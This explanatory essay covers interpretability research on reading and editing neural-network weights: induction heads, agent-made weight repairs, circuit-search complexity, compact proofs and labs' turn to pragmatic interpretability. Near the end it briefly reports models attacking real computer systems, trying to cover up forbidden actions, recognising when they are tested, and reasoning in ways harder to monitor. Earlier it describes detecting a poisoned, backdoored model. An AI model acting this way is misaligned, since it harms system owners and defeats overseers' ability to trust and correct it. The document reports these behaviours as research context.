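The copying heads are the best example of a procedure that a model read from weights. Such a head, usually called an induction head, continues repeated patterns: after "A B … A", it makes "B" more likely. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed how to analyse one by multiplying its weight matrices. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, a head at that position attends to an earlier position j according to a score, and copies information from there:

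score = xᵢᵀMxⱼ  and  output = Nxⱼ

M combines the head's query and key matrices, and N its value and output matrices. Only these two products affect what the head does.

As in the small transformer that Christensen and Smith decomposed, a head in an earlier layer first adds information about the previous token to each position. If N′ is that head's value-output product, it adds N′xⱼ₋₁ at position j. The later head's score then includes the term

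xᵢᵀ(MN′)xⱼ₋₁

Suppose that MN′ is the identity matrix, that the tokens A and B are the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the model is at the second A in the text "A B A". This term is 1 for B, because the token before B is an A, and 0 for the second A, because the token before it is a B. It is also 0 for the first A, which has no token before it. The head therefore attends to B, and if N is close to the identity too, it copies B to the current position. A researcher can test for this by multiplying matrices, without giving the network any text.

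Kundu gave Claude only the four middle layers of each language model, with 24 heads and about 7.1 million weights, and left out the tables that turn characters into vectors and back. Claude could do matrix arithmetic in Python but could not run any layer on an input. Kundu checked its code for violations and found none. Claude separated the directions that carry position from those that carry characters, then looked for heads that attend a fixed number of steps back. It multiplied the matrices of heads in different layers and compared the results with those for random matrices. This pointed to later heads that match on the preceding character and copy the character that follows it.

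To check the answers, Kundu ran the full models on random characters repeated twice and measured which heads attended to the right place. One head in each model passed the threshold, and Claude had named it in all 15 runs. Claude also named some weaker heads in two of the models, but every head it named scored higher than every head it left out. Its main error was assuming that heads attending to the previous token must be in the first layer, so it never found the strongest one in the Python model, which was in the third layer.

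This result helps explain why Claude could find the copying procedure but not the language. Copying depends on whether two characters are the same and works the same way for all characters, so a reader can recognise it without knowing which vector stands for which letter. Claude recalled the method from published research, but it couldn't have recalled which heads to pick in networks Kundu had just trained.

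Matrix products can still suggest connections that a network doesn't use. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that superposition can produce large products between parts of a network that never interact on real text. A reading from weights therefore needs to be checked by running the model, as Kundu did.

For the sycophancy test, Kundu trained pairs of models, one to answer correctly and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. The models trained to answer correctly still did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, so the two models in a pair really differed in whether they copied the user. From the weights alone, Claude picked the sycophantic model every time, because that model's late heads copied answer labels more strongly. But the heads Claude named did not pass Kundu's test of how much more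 they attended to the suggestion, so Kundu could not confirm where the difference lay. When Claude could also see attention patterns, it named other heads, and those passed.

### Repairs that replace the procedure

In the MountainCar task, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Kundu's faulty network always pushed right and failed in all 1,024 test episodes. Claude diagnosed the problem from the weights, the task's source code and one recorded episode, and wrote an edit without testing it. In each of five attempts, the edited network succeeded in at least 99.9 per cent of episodes. The best edit changed 1.5 per cent of the 4,547 weights and reached 100 per cent.

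None of these edits corrected what the network had learned. Each turned one hidden unit into a detector for the direction of motion,

unit = tanh(1000 × velocity)

which is close to 1 when the car moves right and −1 when it moves left. Claude then connected this unit to the output so strongly that the car always pushed the way it was already moving, a textbook solution. The best edit overruled the other units, and the remaining four disconnected them. Claude used hidden unit 0 each time, but presumably any of the other 63 would have done. For LunarLander, it rebuilt a published controller from memory, which raised successful landings from zero to 85.6 per cent. These repairs show that Claude can write a known procedure into weights, but they reveal almost nothing about where the old one was.

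Procedures written in this way are unusually easy to read back. Astra's network for the game Breakout used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to translate the network into Python without running it, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Weights can therefore explain behaviour completely when the network was written as a compact program. Astra did much worse at writing networks to recognise handwritten digits, a task with no short list of rules. These networks averaged 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 97 per cent for a trained network of the same design.

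### Two ways to stop a loop

The most widely reported result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. About 93 per cent of its answers on MATH-500 reached the 32,768-token limit. In Kundu's tests, every answer it finished was correct, so its low score came from failing to stop.

Astra could examine the weights in Python and run the model on a budget of 50 batches. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed its method from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version, and ran the model on them. The average difference between their residual streams gave a loop direction, u. So it found the direction from activations, not from weights alone. It then changed columns of the matrices that carry the MLPs' output in layers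 15 and 19:

new column = old column − α(uᵀ × old column)u

With α = 1, a column no longer writes anything along u. Astra used α = 6 on 64 columns in each layer, so a column that had added 1 along u now subtracted 5, pushing the model away from looping. In an earlier trial, removing a random direction had barely helped, so the choice of direction mattered.

Claude found the same fault but changed the end of the model. With 50 batches, it scaled the final normalisation to 0.68 of its original strength, which shrinks every logit by the same factor. It also made the model less likely to produce the word "Wait", which often began a repetition, and more likely to produce the marker that ends its thinking.

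| Edit | Where | Weights changed | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | MLPs in layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Claude's | Final normalisation and five rows of the token table | 6,144 | 6.7% to 58.1% |
| Only the normalisation part of Claude's | Final normalisation | 1,024 | 6.7% to 20.9% |

Part of Claude's improvement came from a change that doesn't require editing weights. A language model divides its logits by a setting called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and a higher temperature makes its output more varied. Kundu ran Qwen at 0.6, so multiplying the logits by 0.6 has the same effect as raising the temperature to 1. If one token's logit is 1.2 higher than another's, this makes the first token 3.3 times as likely as the second instead of 7.4 times. The smaller logits also made an existing penalty on repeated tokens relatively stronger.

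Kundu applied the normalisation change alone to measure its effect. Across the three budgets tested, it accounted for 28 to 35 per cent of the gain on MATH-500, about half of the gain on GSM8K, and nearly all of the gain in following instructions. Claude's edit with 25 batches also changed only the output stage. With 10 batches, a software fault kept Claude from saving changes to the token table, so it altered layers 20 to 23 instead and still reached 51.4 per cent.

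One edit to layers 15 and 19 repaired looping, and so did another to the output stage. As with edits to facts, a successful repair shows only that the edited place gives control over the behaviour, not that the fault is stored there. The two edits don't seem to act on the same signal, because the loop direction in Kundu's activation data was almost at right angles to the output directions that Claude changed. A loop may be easy to break at several points, since each repetition makes the next one more likely.

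Neither edit located a procedure for mathematics. Both studies tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, and neither found an edit that helped. Barry's results suggest that Astra's particular choice of weights was not essential. Barry kept Astra's direction but let a standard optimisation method choose eight columns per layer. The resulting edit changed about 16,000 weights, and the edited model scored 51.7 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for Astra's edit in the same tests.

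### Larger networks and trained readers

Weights are harder to read when the inputs have no revealing layout. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra pairs of language models with 190 million parameters, with one model in each pair trained to write gibberish after a trigger word. Astra picked the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poisoned data was present throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when it came at the end. It never identified the trigger. In the easier case, it noticed that some rare tokens had been trained in only one of the two models and mistook them for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish.

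Researchers have also trained models specifically to interpret weights. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) reasons that a network's weights and design fully determine its behaviour, so another network might learn to turn them into an interpretation. Much earlier research predicted simpler properties, such as how well a network would perform. Ahmed describes two more ambitious systems. Diff Interpretation Tuning trains adapters that describe how finetuning has changed a model's weights. Weight Oracles, which Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt developed in 2026, are language models trained to read raw weights, while ordinary code does the calculations that involve no weights. In held-out tests, they simulated small transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

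Simulating a network is a demanding test of whether a language model can read weights, because it has to use the actual numbers and can't rely on the name of a familiar dataset. But the language model could do every multiplication correctly and still fail to identify that the network was copying repeated text. To explain the procedure, it would also have to predict what the network does on a whole range of inputs without working through each one.

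## Limits of explaining behaviour by weights

A network's weights and design determine everything it does, but nobody can use a list of 67 million numbers as an explanation. A useful explanation is shorter than the weights and predicts what the network will do on new inputs. Results from theory and from small networks suggest that there may be too many such explanations to choose between, finding one may take too long, and a short one may leave out too much.

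### Many explanations for one network

Reordering or rescaling a network's neurons changes its weights but not the function it computes. In a 2025 conference paper, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that behaviour can have more than one explanation even when the weights stay fixed. They used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and tried both of the usual approaches. In the first, a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what it computes. In the second, the researcher writes down an algorithm and then searches the network for activations that match its variables, as in distributed alignment search.

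One of their networks had learned the task from the first section, detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced the behaviour without error. On average, 536 different assignments of logic gates fitted each circuit, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. When they started from algorithms and looked for matching activations, they found 159 minimal matches that passed every patching test.

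Part of this variety is harmless. Take the two-neuron network for the same task:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)  output = A − 2B

We can read A as "at least one input is on", B as "both are on", and the output as "A but not B". We can also read A as "neither is on" and the output as "not A and not B". This is the same explanation in other words, and renaming one hidden unit like this doubles the number of readings. A third reading differs in substance because it treats the units as doing arithmetic. A counts the inputs that are on, B counts those beyond the first, and the output is A minus twice B. The logical and arithmetical readings give the same output for all four combinations of on and off, so running the network on those combinations can't show which is right. Running it on ½ and ½ distinguishes them, because only the arithmetical reading predicts the result, which is 1.

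Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. It may be enough that it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, and two explanations that do this equally well can coexist. Someone who wants to understand the network may need stricter criteria, or several kinds of test at once. The 85 circuits are a bigger problem for the question of storage than the 536 readings. If all 85 can carry out the procedure, a sufficiency test gives no reason to place the procedure in one rather than another. Some may be a smaller circuit plus connections that do nothing, and a test of necessity would probably shorten the list.

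### The cost of searching

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of heads could be the circuit for a behaviour, too many for any computer to test. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied circuit discovery in MLPs and found that, for many versions of the problem, almost certainly no method can always avoid such a search.

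Finding the smallest circuit that preserves a network's output on a single input is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe no method can always do it in a reasonable time. Finding the smallest circuit that works on every input seems to be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit can mean trying every possible input, and 30 on-or-off input values have over a billion combinations. Many of these problems stay hard even when the network has few layers or an approximate answer is enough.

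Adolfi and colleagues also found easier questions. One is to find a circuit that works on a given input and has at least one part known to be indispensable to it. If the 144 heads are added back one at a time in a fixed order, the behaviour fails at the start and works by the end, so at some point adding a single head makes it work. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range containing that change, finds the head in eight tests. The resulting circuit works and would fail without that head, but it could also contain a hundred heads that do nothing.

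These results concern the worst case. A problem counts as hard if some networks would be hard to analyse, even if no training process would produce those networks. Large practical cases of other NP-hard problems are often manageable, and Adolfi and colleagues show how to translate some circuit questions into forms for which good search methods already exist. Wang and colleagues found a 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small without testing 10⁴³ sets, but they couldn't show that it was the smallest, and their tests showed that it was incomplete. This is roughly what we would expect from the theory, since a search that relies on shortcuts can find a useful circuit without proving that it is complete or the smallest possible.

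### The same weights on other inputs

Adolfi and colleagues distinguish local circuits, which only have to work on one input, from global circuits, which have to work on all inputs. Most published circuits are in between and cover a family of prompts. The two-neuron network shows how much the choice of family matters.

| Inputs allowed | What the network computes |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1, never both on | Whether at least one is on |
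| 0 or 1, at least one on | Whether they are not both on |
| 0 or 1, any combination | Whether exactly one is on |
| Any positive numbers | Their sum s if s is at most 1, and 2 − s if it is more |

Neuron B never switches on for the inputs in the first row. A researcher who tested only those inputs would leave B out of the circuit and describe the network as detecting whether any input is on. Every experiment on those inputs would confirm this description, but it would fail when both inputs were on.

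The indirect-object procedure in GPT-2 small and the bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's sparse model also failed on inputs outside a limited range, as the explanations of how they work had predicted.

Researchers usually state the range of inputs that an explanation covers. This is a small restriction, because a procedure is itself defined by a range of inputs. It matters more in a language model, because users can type anything. An explanation that covers a stated set of prompts gives no assurance about other prompts, and extending it to all prompts means solving the harder of Adolfi and colleagues' two search problems.

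### Explanations as proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much a short explanation leaves out. They did this by turning explanations into mathematical proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some number. They trained 151 networks to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

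All of them work in much the same way. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so a number larger by three gets about 41 times as much. The head then copies whatever it attends to, which gives the largest number the highest score.

Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs would prove its accuracy without an explanation of how it works. A proof that uses the explanation can skip most of that computation, but it has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

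| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst within each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two of the weight products with simple approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on what the approximations omit | 4 million | 0.0003% |

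The guarantee in the last row is worthless, although the network is as accurate as before. The cause is the small weights that seem to have no structure. Removing them in an ordinary ablation seems to do no harm. When Gross and colleagues deleted the small part of the attention scores that depends on a number's position, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. In the part that depends on the numbers themselves, one simple pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so the weaker patterns are easy to mistake for noise.

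But the attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices in a row, and a proof has to account for how the leftovers in each might combine. Suppose each matrix has leftover entries of size 0.1 with random signs, and each entry of a product is a sum of 32 terms. The leftovers mostly cancel, and a typical entry of the final product is about 0.02. If every sign lined up in the worst way, it would be about 3.3, roughly 180 times as large. The real leftovers don't line up this way, but Gross and colleagues could show this only by multiplying out the full matrices. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for people to find.

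The deletion experiment and the proof lead to different conclusions about whether the small weights can be ignored, because they address different goals. Ignoring these weights barely affects predictions of the network's usual behaviour, but it can completely invalidate a guarantee about every input.

Better understanding can recover some of this loss. To bound the sum of two quantities that both depend on y, a proof that uses little computation can take the lowest value of each separately. If the first is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, and the second is the reverse, their sum is always 10, but the two minimums add up to 0. If the second quantity is known to depend almost entirely on y, the proof can move its average for each y into the first before taking minimums, which restores the 10. This trick raised the guarantee of the third proof in the table from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent. Among the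 proofs that approximate the attention scores by a single pattern, the guarantee also tended to be tighter for networks in which the approximation was more accurate. Proofs can therefore be used to grade explanations, which is why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a promising standard.

Even so, the explanations were hardly shorter than the weights. Gross and colleagues counted how many numbers someone would still have to look up after accepting each explanation. A table of all the network's outputs would require about a billion. The second proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. The network has 8,320 weights, based on the dimensions they give. The two counts measure somewhat different things, but the explanations are still long for a task that takes one sentence to describe. Many of the numbers left to look up come from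 the copying step, which they could describe but not compress.

They suggest relaxing the standard from worst-case guarantees to typical-case estimates. Bushnaq and colleagues reached a similar position about harmful masks in parameter decomposition.

### Patterns weaker than the noise

A procedure might also be stored in the weights but be undetectable by inspecting them. Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, trained 1,024 five-layer networks on addition modulo 113, half with AdamW and half with a method that adds random noise to every weight at every step. Theorists like the second method because its long-run behaviour is easier to calculate.

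Analysts often split a weight matrix into patterns that each read one direction and write to another, then look at the strongest patterns first. Lee argues that a learned pattern is among them only once it is stronger than the noise. In Lee's settings, a weight affected only by noise and weight decay would typically stray from zero by about 0.17. A 256-by-256 matrix of such weights has patterns with strengths up to about 5.5 from noise alone. According to standard results on large random matrices, if a learned pattern has a strength below about 2.8, the strongest patterns in the noisy matrix are almost unrelated to it. At twice that strength, the match is about 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

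This limits the search for a pattern whose directions are unknown, not what the network can do. Suppose a learned pattern has a strength of 2, well below the threshold. Someone who already knew its input and output directions could multiply the matrix by both and get 2, give or take 0.17. A later layer that responds to the output direction gets the same clear signal. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about a related threshold for noise in data: a different method may still succeed when the strongest patterns are unrelated to the true ones.

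Running the network on real inputs can show which directions matter, so the threshold is a bigger problem for reading raw weights than for methods that also use activations. The threshold is also a side result from small networks to which Lee deliberately added noise, so it provides little evidence about how much is obscured in a language model by ordinary training.

### Sixteen propositions with no parts of their own

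In 1990, decades before these experiments, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon reached a more radical conclusion using a network with 16 inputs, four hidden neurons and one output. They trained it to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", true or false. No weight or neuron was dedicated to a single proposition. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more. Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and no part of it corresponded to the added proposition.

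Ramsey, Stich and Garon challenged the everyday idea of belief. We ordinarily treat beliefs as separate things that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and we suppose that one belief can cause an action while another plays no part. Someone may know that a shop sells milk and that it sells stamps, but go there only for the milk. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that nobody can draw this distinction in their network, because the same weights encode every proposition and all of them contribute to every judgement. They thought it therefore makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused an output. If human memory works like this, they concluded, there are no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

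In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied that shared weights do not imply shared activity, and gave a concrete network as a counterexample. The rotated network from the first section illustrates this. Both of its hidden units are used for both copying jobs, so by the 1990 argument the two jobs should always be active together. But when the inputs are 3 and 0, all the activity in the hidden layer lies along the direction that carries x₁, and none along the direction that carries x₂. Only the job of copying x₁ is causing the output, even though both jobs use the same hidden units.

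The 1990 network may also have stored its propositions more separately than it appeared to. A small change that alters one verdict and leaves the other 15 alone has to meet only 16 conditions, and the network has 73 weights and biases to adjust, so there will normally be many ways to do it. Each proposition then has its own directions in the space of all the weights. Ramsey, Stich and Garon could fairly answer that being able to change a verdict separately doesn't show that the network stored it separately, as the editing experiments also showed. Their argument holds up well against the idea that each proposition has its own weights or neurons. It is much weaker against the idea that propositions are stored in directions or components, which they did not have the tools to look for.

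### Explaining the training instead

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out that a program of fewer than 100 lines can define and train a network that recognises objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. They think researchers should try to understand the network's architecture, training objective and learning rule, which can be described briefly, rather than its weights. They suggest that neuroscientists, likewise, may learn more from how brains develop and learn than from the connections that result.

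Several findings fit this view. The design of the addition networks determined whether they used the Clock or the Pizza, and the learning rule largely determined how many neurons took part. Lee's main result is a more detailed example. Lee copied each network, changed one layer of the copy, continued training both, and measured how much the other layers changed in response. Late in training, the layers nearest the changed one responded most and the furthest least in 99.6 per cent of the AdamW networks and 92.1 per cent of the noisy ones, up from 30.3 and 26.1 per cent early on.

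Lee traces this to neighbouring layers lining up, so that the pattern one layer outputs most strongly is also the one the next layer responds to most strongly. For the noisy networks, the learning rule explains why some layers line up and others don't, without any need to know what a layer computes. Weight decay removes 0.02 per cent of any mismatch at every step, so less than 2 per cent would be left after 20,000 steps if nothing restored it. The ReLU restores it where neurons switch on and off on different inputs. The rule therefore implies that some neighbours should fail to line up, as the second and third layers of the noisy networks did for that reason.

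It also doesn't reveal what the network has learned. Fourteen of the AdamW networks memorised their training sums and never got more than 3 per cent of the others right, and the nearest layers responded most in all 14. The same training recipe had produced networks with a procedure for addition and networks without one, and the pattern was the same in both. In the parity networks of Michaud and colleagues, the random seed alone could affect whether one task could be removed without the other. The 100 lines also leave out the training data, which for a language model is usually far longer than the weights. Explaining the recipe is a good way to learn what networks of a certain kind tend to be like, but someone still has to examine a particular model to find out whether it has a hidden backdoor.

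### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year. The team now tries to work directly on problems it considers critical to artificial general intelligence going well, and chooses those where its skills give it an advantage. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal. The team still welcomes exploratory research, but recommends setting a time limit and checking the results against a proxy task. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only if those fail.

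Nanda gave an example in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's researchers had found signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when they were testing it, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. They steered its activations to reduce that awareness and watched what changed. This let them answer a practical question without fully explaining any mechanism. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that he considers the most ambitious vision for interpretability "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

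Anthropic's team made a similar shift a year later. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Fully describing a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, though they are not yet reliable enough to serve as a main safeguard.

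Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and they can't wait for a complete theory.

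Critics of the pragmatic turn worry about the research it will crowd out. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement argues that the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to scoring research by proxy tasks, because studying a model's insides takes extra effort and these tasks compare the result with methods that never look inside. Research is then kept if it scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. The essay adds that tools which turn activations into text can describe thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words.

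Other researchers think that full reverse engineering has become more practical. Cammarata argues that networks can be studied directly, with AI agents running the experiments at scale, and Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons can be interpretable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Faster experiments would help most with describing the parts and testing the descriptions. They would help less with splitting the network if many ways of splitting it fit equally well.

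The proofs probably provide the best argument for continuing this work. A monitor that catches known kinds of misbehaviour is not guaranteed to catch new kinds, and in the max-of-four networks the only guarantees that took little computation came from knowing the mechanism. Those guarantees were weak even for a network with 8,320 weights. The urgency Lindsey describes is a good reason to put other research first, but it is not evidence that procedures can't be found in weights. Nanda's doubts are relevant to that question, but they concern understanding a frontier model as a whole, which is a much larger task than locating one procedure.
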